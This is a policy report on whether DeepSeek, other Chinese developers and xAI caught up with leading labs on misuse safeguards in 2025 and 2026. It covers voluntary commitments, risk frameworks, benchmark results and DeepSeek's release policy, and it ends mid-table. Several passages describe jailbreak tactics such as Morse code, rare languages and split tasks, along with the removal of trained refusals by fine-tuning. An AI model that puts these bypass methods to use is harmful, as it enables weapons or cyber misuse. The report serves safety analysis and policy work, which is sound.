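# Whether lagging AI developers converged on misuse safeguards during 2025 and 2026

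## What are misuse safeguards, and what would count as convergence?

A misuse safeguard is any measure that makes it harder to use an AI model for deliberate harm. Governments and developers worry most about large biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and using a model to help cause one is called catastrophic misuse. Developers build some safeguards into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. Other safeguards work outside the model, such as filters on a hosted service or checks on users. A developer can also choose not to release a model.

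In early 2025 the makers of highly capable models differed greatly in their misuse safeguards. The leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published rules for testing their models for dangerous abilities and had defences in operation. The Chinese company DeepSeek, other Chinese developers and Elon Musk's xAI had little that an outsider could see. They lagged in safeguards, though not necessarily in ability. Did they catch up by the end of 2026, and what prompted any changes they made?

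Convergence matters partly because attackers can choose which model to use. Strong safeguards at three companies do little to prevent an attack if a fourth company's model offers comparable help without them. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, developers (in their model reports) and the risk teams of government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern.

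The other part concerns markets. Safeguards cost money and annoy some users, and few customers ask for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with more than 100 expert contributors, notes that content filters need extra computing power. Withholding a dangerous ability can also mean withholding one that sells. The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of coding skill, which businesses pay for and hackers can also use. Most of the people an attack would hurt are not the developer's customers. Misuse safeguards are therefore a demanding test of incentive-based optimism, the view that commercial self-interest will lead AI developers to make their systems adequately safe.

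### The layers of defence

No single safeguard is dependable, so developers combine several and hope that one will stop what another lets through. Engineers call this defence in depth. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the research institute GovAI, lists five current practices: filtering training data, training the model further afterwards, monitoring, controlling access, and evaluating the model before release. Protecting the model's files against theft is a sixth.

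Developers can apply the earliest safeguard before training a language model, by removing dangerous material from the text it will learn from. For instance, they can take out virology papers that would make the model more useful to someone working on a dangerous pathogen. A model cannot easily reproduce what was never in its training text. However, *Position* (2026), a paper mainly about the risk that censors could use the same techniques, notes that someone can still supply the missing knowledge later, through further training or by giving the model the relevant documents. Filtering is also expensive and prone to error, because the text comes in many languages, the harmfulness of a passage often depends on context, and a crude filter removes useful biology along with the dangerous kind. The method seems to work better on whole fields of knowledge, such as those behind weapons development,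 than on simple behaviours such as offensive language.

Next, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers and on human ratings of its own answers, partly so that it will refuse to help with a weapon. This training changes how the model responds to such requests but doesn't remove the underlying knowledge, so the model is still vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make it give help that its developer trained it to refuse. People have written forbidden requests in Morse code or in languages that are scarce in training text, such as Swahili, and have split harmful tasks into pieces that each look innocent. Developers train the model against such attacks, but they need an example of each attack first, so attackers tend to stay ahead. Bengio and colleagues report in the 2025 update that one crowd-sourcing effort produced over 60,000 successful attacks on leading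 models. By the developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025, attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

Classifiers are separate programs that scan what the user sends and what the model returns, and block either one if it looks dangerous. An attacker then has to get past both the model and the classifier. Bengio and colleagues, in the 2026 report, rate classifiers as very effective at reducing misuse, though attacks designed to defeat each layer in turn have succeeded against them. Classifiers also use the computing power mentioned earlier and block some legitimate biologists and security engineers.

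A classifier that checks one exchange at a time will miss a plan spread over many. For example, a person could ask in one conversation how to reach a car's ignition switch, and in another which of its wires to touch together, without saying anything alarming in either. Account monitoring looks for patterns across a user's activity, and the developer can then warn the user or close the account. However, enforcement can hinder useful safety research, and some misuse is hard to detect even from a user's whole history. Filters and monitoring together make up a developer's service guardrails, which run on the company's servers and are not part of the model's files.

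Developers also need to guard those files. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and anyone who copies them has the model. In February 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the company's security scale to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast. Anthropic was then at the second level, which he called strong but fairly ordinary for a technology company. The third level is meant to stop theft by capable non-state groups, and the fourth and fifth are meant to stop theft by states. According to Bengio and colleagues, no one had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025, but they also cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

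The remaining layer is the decision about release. A developer can keep a model for internal use, offer it to selected customers, open it to everyone through an app or a programming interface, or publish the weights. It can also move through these stages slowly and watch for trouble at each. The decision depends heavily on capability evaluations, which test what harmful tasks a model could help with if it did not refuse. During 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not rule out, based on such tests, that new models could help someone create a biological weapon. All three released the models anyway, with stronger protections that included tighter security and real-time monitoring. The leading developers were still adding to their defences after early 2025, so a lagging developer had to add safeguards faster than they did to catch up. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier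 AI risk* described layers that begin well before any customer is involved, with sandboxes for models under research and close monitoring of models in internal use.

### What survives a download

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek released its R1 model this way in January 2025, and Alibaba does the same with its Qwen models. This greatly helps researchers and companies that cannot afford to train their own models, but it also removes most of the layers just described.

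Once a developer releases a model's weights, its service guardrails no longer apply to anyone who runs the model on a private machine. That person's requests don't pass through the developer's classifiers, and there is no account for the developer to close. Protecting the weights from theft also becomes pointless. The developer can't undo the release, either. Hosting sites can take the model down, which stops casual users, but anyone who has saved a copy can keep it and share it.

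The developer trains refusals into a model's weights, so anyone who obtains the weights gets the refusals too. But the new owner can remove them by fine-tuning, which means continuing the model's training on a small set of new examples. Researchers have tried to make models resist this through unlearning, which means suppressing dangerous knowledge after training. Bengio and colleagues report in the 2025 update that others have reversed the effect with fewer than 100 examples.

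Data filtering resists tampering best. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues estimate that it is about ten times as effective as defences added after training at preventing harmful fine-tuning. *Position* explains why by comparing how hard each kind of safeguard is to undo. Whoever runs a model can easily change the controls that operate while it runs. Undoing defences added after training takes the weights and a moderate to high amount of computing power and skill. Undoing the filter completely means training the model again from scratch, which only a well-resourced organisation with its own training infrastructure can do. Adding the missing material back is easier, so filtering makes misuse harder but does not rule it out.

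A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can also test the model by attacking it before release. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its first open-weight models since 2019, it reported that versions it had deliberately fine-tuned for harm still fell short of its threshold for high capability. This kind of test provides evidence about what a determined user could extract, which counting refusals cannot do if users can remove them.

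One model can therefore have two quite different levels of protection. DeepSeek's hosted service can have filters that the downloadable copy of the same model lacks, so testing the service doesn't show how the model behaves on a user's own hardware. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, points out that the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models limits what safeguards under a developer's control can do. These limits matter more when the models are capable, and by early 2026 the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks.

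### Where the developers stood in early 2025

The main public yardstick at the time was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises. The British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that sixteen organisations had agreed to them. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, lists nine American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Inflection AI. The other seven were Mistral AI from France, Cohere from Canada, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. All sixteen promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In a safety framework, a developer explains how it will test models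 for dangerous abilities and what it will do when it finds them.

The signatories promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and involve outside evaluators where appropriate. If no measure could bring a model's risk down far enough, they would not develop or deploy it at all. They faced no penalty for breaking these promises. The companies also chose their own thresholds, so two signatories could both keep their word while tolerating very different risks.

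Singer (2025) points out in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit. DeepSeek did not sign, but in December 2024 it and sixteen other Chinese companies made a set of domestic commitments with similar language.

By March 2025, a month after the deadline, ten of the original sixteen signatories had published the promised policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research organisation that had proposed the idea of such policies in 2023, also counted policies from Magic and Nvidia, for a total of twelve. Two more signatories, IBM and Samsung, had published documents that METR described as similar but did not count. METR listed nothing from the other four: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. None of the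 twelve companies was Chinese.

METR also checked the policies for nine elements, including capability thresholds, security for model weights, conditions for halting deployment, and accountability arrangements. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all nine. xAI, whose policy was still a draft, had five. It lacked conditions for stopping deployment or development, a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, and accountability arrangements. That put xAI between the leading developers and DeepSeek, which had no such document for METR to examine. The count is a crude measure, however, because Microsoft and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, also had all nine elements, and that doesn't show that their working defences matched Anthropic's.

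The most quoted evidence about DeepSeek came from a competitor, Anthropic's Amodei, in an interview that *ChinaTalk* released on 5 February 2025, about two weeks after R1 appeared (Schneider, 2025). Amodei said that one of Anthropic's national security tests checked whether a model could produce information about biological weapons that people cannot find through Google or easily get from textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested", with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against generating the material. He did not think models at the time were "literally dangerous in this way", but said they might become so later that year or the next.

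The claim is serious and Amodei was in a position to know, but it has weaknesses as evidence. He gave no scores and did not describe the questions. His company, which ran the test, competes with DeepSeek, and in the same interview he argued for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Commentators in China noticed. In one reply translated in ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek*, the commentator agreed that safety mattered but warned against people who use it as a shield for "technological hegemony".

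A written answer in the record of a June 2025 House committee hearing (U.S. Congress, 2025) gives some support to Amodei's statement, reporting that R1 rarely refused dangerous questions about national security compared with American models. The answer used Anthropic's Claude models as a point of comparison, so it may not be independent of his statement. It also estimates that R1 temporarily cut American developers' lead over Chinese ones from eighteen months to six. DeepSeek was therefore close behind in ability, but on this evidence its model had almost no resistance to misuse.

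### Four levels of evidence

A single verdict on convergence would mislead, because a developer can sign safety commitments while its model does badly on safety tests. DeepSeek signed such commitments that December, and within two months a competitor reported that DeepSeek's model had no protection against one of the gravest forms of misuse.

Promises are the easiest to make and to check, since a company either signed or did not. Published documents are more informative, because outsiders can hold a company to a framework with thresholds and procedures. But some documents are more binding than others, and companies vary in how far they follow them. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei said that no law required such policies in his industry and that compliance varied. In their 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly,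 with the best record on marking AI-generated content and the worst on securing model weights.

Safeguards in use are the classifiers, monitoring systems and release restrictions that a developer actually operates. Outsiders can see these only in part. They can read what a company reports when it releases a model and check whether the weights are available, but they may not notice if the company runs a filter without announcing it, or announces one and later relaxes it.

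Measured resistance comes closest to what matters, which is how hard it is to get dangerous help. Safeguard evaluations measure it by testing how reliably a model or service withholds such help, including under attack. A sound judgement also needs a separate capability evaluation, because a weak model that answers every question about pathogens may be less dangerous than a strong one that refuses nine times in ten. Results also depend on the testers' effort, since a model that refuses every plain request can still fail against the first competent jailbreak.

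Convergence, at any of these levels, means that the gap between lagging and leading developers narrowed on a stated measure over a stated period. A laggard can improve without converging if the leader improves more. In a hypothetical example, a test scores models by the percentage of harmful requests they refuse. Over two years, the laggard rises from 20 to 50 and the leader from 60 to 95. The laggard's score has more than doubled, but the gap has grown from 40 points to 45.

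| Invented case | Laggard's score | Leader's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both improve, the leader by more | 20 to 50 | 60 to 95 | 40 to 45 |
| The leader weakens its safeguards | 20 to 20 | 60 to 30 | 40 to 10 |
| The test is too easy | 60 to 100 | 100 to 100 | 40 to 0 |

Such an outcome would still be good news in one way, because an attacker who goes to the most permissive model would find it harder to misuse than before, however other models had changed. The same figures look worse when counted as failures. The laggard lets through 80 of every 100 harmful requests at the start and 50 at the end, while the leader lets through 40 and then 5, so the laggard's failure rate goes from twice the leader's to ten times the leader's. In other cases, the difference between two developers can shrink while the ratio grows, or the reverse, so anyone claiming convergence has to state which measure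 they are using.

A gap can also close because the leader's safeguards get worse. In the table's middle case, the laggard does nothing while the leader drops from 60 to 30, perhaps because it removed a costly filter. The developers have converged, but misuse has become easier, so their individual scores matter as much as the gap between them.

In the last case, which is harder to spot, the test consists of blunt requests that a well-trained model refuses every time. The leader scores 100 from the start and cannot improve, so the gap disappears when the laggard also reaches 100. On a harder test with practised attackers, the leader might score 85 and the laggard 25. METR's nine elements are open to the same problem. The three leading developers already had all nine in March 2025, so their scores could not rise, and another company could match them by writing the missing paragraphs without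 building anything.

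## What did Chinese companies and laboratories jointly promise?

DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, drafted them through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium that the ministry guides. Although signing was voluntary, Singer argues that the ministry's backing gives the promises weight, because Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities and the alliance's earlier recommendations became the basis for regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

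The first signatories listed in the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) included many of China's best-known model developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, SenseTime, iFlytek and ByteDance, which signed through its cloud business. The other six were Ant Group, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, the security company 360, China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, was not on the list.

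### Six promises without a stopping rule

In the first commitment, companies promise to put someone in charge of safety, set up a specialist team, define "realistic safety risk baselines" and take appropriate precautions when they release open models. The second is to have their red teams, testers who play the part of attackers, try to make a model fail before they release or update it. The third is to protect training data from tampering and users' data from leaks. The fourth is to test the security of the hardware and software behind their services and prepare for incidents. The fifth is to tell the public about their safety measures and about each model's abilities, limits and risks. The sixth is to study the safety of the most advanced systems and share what they learn.

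The commitments don't mention catastrophic misuse, though a company could use most of these measures against it. The second commitment calls for testing how models perform in fields such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. The sixth gives bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" as examples of risks to study. Neither mentions weapons or the use of models in cyberattacks.

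Singer found that the Chinese commitments closely resemble the Seoul commitments, with identical wording in places. They are more thorough on data and infrastructure security, and they include a line on open releases, which matters because Chinese developers publish many of their models. However, they lack the thresholds for intolerable risk and the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risk stays above them, which are central to the Seoul text. A "risk baseline" might serve as a threshold, but each company defines its own, and the commitments specify no consequence if a model fails to meet it. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI.

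Because of this omission, a company that signed the Chinese commitments could publish the weights of a model that it had found could help someone make a pathogen. If it had a safety team, ran its tests and described the risk in the model's documentation, it would not clearly have broken any of the six promises.

In July 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions with government support, presented a revised version of the commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The new version addresses misuse slightly more directly. The first five commitments are the same in the full text, which the Chinese security news site Secrss reprinted. The sixth now includes a promise to study more closely how people might abuse AI in frontier fields, and to prevent such abuse in high-risk situations. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness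 in China* (2025) treats this addition as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. A new seventh commitment covers international exchange and public education.

The drafters did not define frontier risks, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* report on the conference points out. Concordia AI is a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety. The drafters seem to have known about the problem, since CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, warned at the same session that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The revised text still had no thresholds and no duty to stop.

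### Forty-three practices and a disputed second round

In March 2025 CAICT began collecting examples of how signatories were carrying out the original commitments. Eighteen companies disclosed 43 practices in July. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, lists their subjects, including the structure of safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. Five more companies had signed by then, bringing the total to 22: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None of the five was a leading developer of general-purpose models.

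These disclosures went further than signing, but they gave outsiders little to check. Concordia AI called them relatively generic and found no detailed insight into individual companies' practices. CAICT itself describes verification as future work and suggests that sandbox tests and work with third parties could confirm that the disclosures are true and the measures work.

CAICT illustrates basic compliance rules with Alibaba's requirements on personal information, content safety, model safety and intellectual property, but it uses OpenAI's safety framework to show how a company can decide which frontier risks it will accept. CAICT had collected all 43 disclosures, so it would probably have known of a good Chinese example if there was one, though this doesn't prove that no Chinese company had comparable rules. The industry alliance runs a safety benchmark with more than a million test items,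 but these have mainly concerned content safety, data security and ethics. The alliance added a category for frontier risks in 2025.

The July revision also led to a dispute over whether the companies were losing interest. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a guest commentary published after the conference, said that DeepSeek and other important companies were conspicuously absent from a second round of commitments, and that none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. A reply to the commentary argued that the supposed second round was only the alliance's plan for future work, so companies had nothing to sign yet. It also said DeepSeek was among the companies that had just disclosed how they were implementing the original commitments.

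The published text supports the reply about signatures. Members of the research network launched the revised commitments, and CAICT's announcement presented disclosure and testing as the next steps with companies that had already signed. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that it had withdrawn, and CAICT still counted 22 signatories in January 2026. AI Frontiers has a stronger case for treating compliance as the real test, because generic, unverified disclosures can't show whether DeepSeek or any other signatory kept its promises.

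### Yellow lines and red lines

Another document from the same conference, version 1.0 of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, did contain thresholds. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research laboratory, published it with Concordia AI. The framework sets out six stages for developers: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the risks, evaluating them against the thresholds, reducing them, and governing the whole process.

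The thresholds grew out of the "45-degree law", a 2024 proposal by the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, that AI safety should improve in proportion to AI capability. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) develops the idea with two boundaries. A red line marks an extreme risk that developers must not let a model reach, and a yellow line gives early warning that a model is getting close. Models below the yellow line need only basic testing, while models above it need stricter safety measures. The paper presents the yellow line as an extension of existing schemes such as Anthropic's, so the Chinese framework is partly based on the leading developers' policies.

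To judge how a model could contribute to an unacceptable outcome, a developer looks at three things together:

- **Deployment environment:** the setting in which the model runs, including the tools it can use and the oversight around it.
- **Threat source:** where the harm would come from, such as a criminal group.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen.

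*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) applies this method to cyberattacks. The environment could be a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) or a secret government facility with a private store of unknown software flaws. The threat source could be a criminal who wants to automate cheap attacks or a state running a long campaign against several targets. The enabling capabilities include coding, reasoning, using software tools and specialist knowledge of security. The same model can therefore pose very different risks depending on who has it and where they run it.

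The developer then places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, it can deploy the model routinely and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, it has to strengthen its safeguards and control deployment. In the red zone, it has to suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk enough. The companies' commitments have no such stopping rule.

### Testing models against the lines

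Shanghai AI Lab published test results for 18 models alongside the framework in July 2025. Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated this work in February 2026 with a new set of 13 models.

| | July 2025 | Version 1.5, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off date for models | 10 July 2025 | 31 January 2026 |
| Chinese developers | Alibaba, DeepSeek | Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent, Zhipu |
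| Other developers | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI |
| Biological and chemical tests | Three | No update |
| Cyber tests | Hacking exercises and autonomous attacks | Autonomous attacks extended to 32 environments |

Three of the tests in July 2025 concerned biological and chemical weapons. In one, models had to find mistakes in biological laboratory protocols, a skill that could help an attacker whose experiments keep failing. The other two tested hazardous knowledge, one in biology and one in chemistry. Shanghai AI Lab rated the troubleshooting results green and the hazardous-knowledge results yellow. Overall, it could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone, and said it would need more detailed threat modelling and testing to reach a firmer conclusion.

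The yellow ratings are hard to interpret as evidence about safeguards because the hazardous-knowledge tests measured both what a model knew and how readily it refused to share it. Users can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, so its knowledge score matters more than a rating that combines the two.

The laboratory tested models' ability to carry out cyberattacks with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text. Each model had a virtual computer with standard hacking tools and unrestricted internet access. The laboratory assumed an attacker with some knowledge who wanted help exploiting known vulnerabilities. In a separate test, models had to work alone, from analysing a vulnerability to producing a working attack. No model crossed the yellow line for cyber offence, but safety scores in this area gradually declined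 among newer models.

The laboratory also compared the models' general abilities. It converted each benchmark result to a scale on which the weakest tested model scores 0 and the strongest scores 1. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, results ranged from 72.0 to 98.2 per cent. DeepSeek's V3 solved 95.1 per cent, which converts to about 0.88. General benchmarks made up half of a model's overall capability score, and tests specific to the risk made up the other half. The method can rank models, but it can't establish that a model has reached a fixed level of danger, and a model's score can change when the laboratory adds a stronger or weaker model to the set. DeepSeek was not far behind on the unconverted results either. Its updated R1 model tied with OpenAI's o4-mini at 86.7 per cent on a mathematics competition, and scored 69.7 per cent on graduate-level science questions, compared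 with 77.8 for o4-mini.

In the February 2026 update, Liu and colleagues made the cyber tests harder by adding 17 complex scenarios to PACEbench, their benchmark for autonomous attacks. Models quickly solved capture-the-flag tasks of low to medium difficulty, but they consistently failed when a task required long planning or complicated reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). They were also poor at changing course after an error. These findings apply to models available by January 2026, and developers have released much stronger ones since.

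Liu and colleagues also proposed a defence in which AI attackers and defenders compete over repeated rounds to get better at fixing vulnerabilities. This can protect computer systems that attackers might target, but it doesn't make a model harder to misuse.

Version 1.5 leaves out two of the original seven risk areas, biological and chemical risks and collusion (several AI agents working together, for example to commit fraud). In February 2026, the laboratory's published results on biological and chemical misuse were therefore still from July 2025 and covered models that their developers had since replaced. The update also didn't include a DeepSeek model, though it did include xAI's Grok 4.

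These gaps make it impossible to use the two rounds to measure whether the lagging developers were catching up. Only Alibaba, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had models in both, and the cyber tests changed between rounds. The reports are better evidence that research methods were converging. AI Frontiers cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who noted that the July 2025 work had moved closer to American and British evaluations in the risks it studied and its methods. The laboratory used Inspect, testing software from the British government's AI safety institute.

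### Who has to follow the framework

Shanghai AI Lab, a research laboratory, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, intended their framework as an example for developers to adopt. It contains a stopping rule, but no commercial developer has to stop at a red line unless it adopts the framework. In July 2025, Chinese companies had signed commitments without such a rule. State backing may have given the framework some influence. At the Shanghai conference, an official from China's economic planning agency praised the 45-degree law as a leading domestic example of thinking about frontier safety, though this praise doesn't bind companies.

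Several months later, public documents still showed little sign of adoption. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, recorded no public safety framework for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu).

The framework had reached version 2.0 by November 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes it and offers a companion document for open-weight models. Version 2.0 kept the six stages and the yellow and red lines. It has specific red lines for cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI. Many of its procedures assume that a developer can restrict access to a model, monitor its use or withdraw it, so the companion adapts each stage for models whose weights are public.

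The companion also adds societal resilience to the three dimensions from version 1.0. Tse and colleagues argue that a developer planning to publish weights should act at an earlier sign of danger, because it will have no service guardrails to catch some of the misuse. They acknowledge that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. They also argue that the added risk at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, because running and modifying the largest models takes so much computing power and expertise.

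Z.ai co-wrote the companion with Concordia AI and supplied three of its eight named contributors. Its involvement matters because it publishes the weights of its own models and had missed the deadline for the safety framework it promised at Seoul. Co-writing the companion shows more commitment than signing the December 2024 text. However, Tse and colleagues present the companion as guidance, without definitive answers on how to balance openness and safety, and helping to write guidance is a smaller step than promising to withhold a dangerous model. DeepSeek has also used the framework's red lines, but how far they constrain it depends on its own release policy.

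## What did DeepSeek publish, and what does its release policy require?

DeepSeek published the weights of R1 in January 2025 without a safety evaluation. It later published two documents relevant to misuse: a safety report on R1 in September 2025 and, in December 2026, a policy on when it will publish a model's weights.

### The safety evaluation of R1

*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* by Guo, Yang and colleagues, on 17 September 2025. Its supplement contained a safety report that the January preprint had lacked. According to an editorial in the journal, DeepSeek added this material because referees had criticised the shortage of information about safety tests. Peer review could not affect the release, because the weights had been public for almost eight months.

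According to the report, DeepSeek tested R1 in four ways. It ran six public safety benchmarks, then wrote 1,120 questions of its own, in Chinese and English, covering discrimination, crime, other harmful behaviour and ethics. It also tested the model in 50 languages and combined its own questions with 2,232 jailbreak prompts.

DeepSeek reported results for the model alone and for the model with an external "risk control system" used in its service. This system first checks the conversation against a list of risky keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to another DeepSeek model, V3, and instructs it to judge whether the service should withdraw the answer.

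| Test | R1 alone | R1 with risk control |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six public benchmarks (higher is safer) | 85.9 | 95.0 |
| HarmBench, one of the six (higher is safer) | 35.0 | 89.3 |
| Unsafe answers to DeepSeek's own questions | 25.2% | 8.5% |
| Unsafe answers to the same questions with jailbreaks | 85.9% | 4.3% |

With the filter on, R1 averaged slightly higher on the public benchmarks than Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 94.6, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 92.2. Guo and colleagues rated R1 without the filter as moderately safe, about level with GPT-4o, and the filtered version as superior. But five of the six benchmarks were too easy to separate the models well, since R1 scored above 94 on each without the filter. Almost all of the difference came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. DeepSeek acknowledged that R1 was weak on HarmBench's copyright-related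 requests, such as those for song lyrics.

Under jailbreak attacks, R1 without a filter gave unsafe answers 85.9 per cent of the time, compared with 30.4 per cent for GPT-4o, 26.2 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 12.1 per cent for OpenAI's o1. The comparison doesn't isolate what each company trained its model to refuse, because outsiders can reach the American models only through hosted services that may have their own filters. But it resembles the choice an attacker has, since an attacker could download R1 and run it without a filter but could not do that with Claude.

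The filter worked even better against jailbreaks than against plain questions, probably because jailbreak prompts are long and strange, which makes them easier to spot. DeepSeek advised other companies that build services on open models to add similar controls. That would protect the public from a careless company, but someone who runs a model on their own machine to plan an attack has no reason to follow the advice.

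Guo and colleagues also warned that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, that its reasoning ability could make those plans more workable, and that users could weaken its protections by fine-tuning it. They did not measure the effect of fine-tuning or evaluate how much R1 could help someone make a biological weapon, so their results neither confirm nor refute Amodei's statement that the model had no blocks against producing bioweapons information. Their results do show that R1 did not give unsafe answers to most harmful questions asked plainly, but that its resistance fell sharply under attack.

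### What DeepSeek kept private

DeepSeek also seems to have quietly completed an evaluation of more serious dangers, known as frontier risks, according to a *South China Morning Post* report relayed by Digitimes and based on unnamed sources. The report didn't give the evaluation's scope or timing, and DeepSeek did not comment. If the report is right, DeepSeek was doing more testing than its public documents suggested. But outsiders can't tell whether the tests covered pathogens, what they found, or whether a bad result would have delayed a release.

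Experts told Digitimes that the Chinese authorities are watchful about threats from AI, and that Chinese companies keep quiet about risks to avoid damaging confidence in the market. Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore, said that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, publish risk assessments partly because doing so helps them raise money. If they are right, the gap in testing between Chinese and American developers is smaller than the gap in what they publish, though nobody can say how much smaller.

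Most of what DeepSeek published around its releases was not about misuse safeguards. Its technical report on V3.2, a model from December 2025, covered architecture, training and performance, and had no safety section like the one in R1's report. In a general guide for users, *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, DeepSeek said that understanding how its models work would help people avoid the risks of improper use. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company's privacy policy, under which DeepSeek collects users' approximate location to detect unusual logins, among other security purposes. Detecting unusual logins protects customers from account theft, but it is not evidence that DeepSeek was looking for customers planning an attack.

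DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate a later model, V4 Pro, and Concordia published the evaluation in November 2026. DeepSeek published its release policy eight days later.

### How the policy grades a model

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek posted the 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* on its website. The summary presents the policy as the company's internal framework for assessing and managing the systemic risks of its models, according to *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), a report in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网), reports that the file was gone from the site a day later. It gives no reason for the removal and describes the text from copies that users had saved. DeepSeek may have been correcting the file or reconsidering it, so the policy's standing is uncertain until the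 company explains.

The policy covers four areas of risk:

- **Cyberattacks:** the ability to carry out attacks on a large scale.
- **Chemical and biological risks:** anything that makes such weapons easier to design, develop, obtain, release, spread or use.
- **Harmful manipulation:** persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or people who make important decisions.
- **Loss of control:** humans becoming unable to steer, change or shut down a model reliably.

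The first two areas concern misuse, as does manipulation when someone uses it deliberately. The fourth is mainly about what a model might do without being asked.

In each area, DeepSeek asks in order what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards can reduce the resulting risk to an acceptable level. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, illustrates the second question by explaining that a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so presents a different risk from one that tends to. This distinction is more useful for loss of control than for misuse, because a person who wants to attack a power grid supplies the intention and, if they have the weights, can train away the model's reluctance.

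The answer to the third question depends on how people will get the model. DeepSeek therefore assesses its hosted services and its open weights separately, and approval for one does not cover the other. Before it publishes weights, it has to test the model again without the service guardrails. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, reports that this retest is meant to approximate the conditions outsiders will have once they hold the weights.

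Testing the model with its filters off is better than testing only the hosted service. On DeepSeek's own jailbreak test, R1 would have looked excellent as a filtered service and very poor as a downloadable model. But switching off the filters leaves the model's trained refusals in place. To show what a skilled attacker could extract, DeepSeek would also have to fine-tune the model for harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

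DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download, and with the leading models that people can use only through a controlled interface. The result determines the model's level in that area. 程 (2026) lists the conditions in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, a detailed account from the technology site Zhidx.

| Level | The model's ability in the area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing weights |
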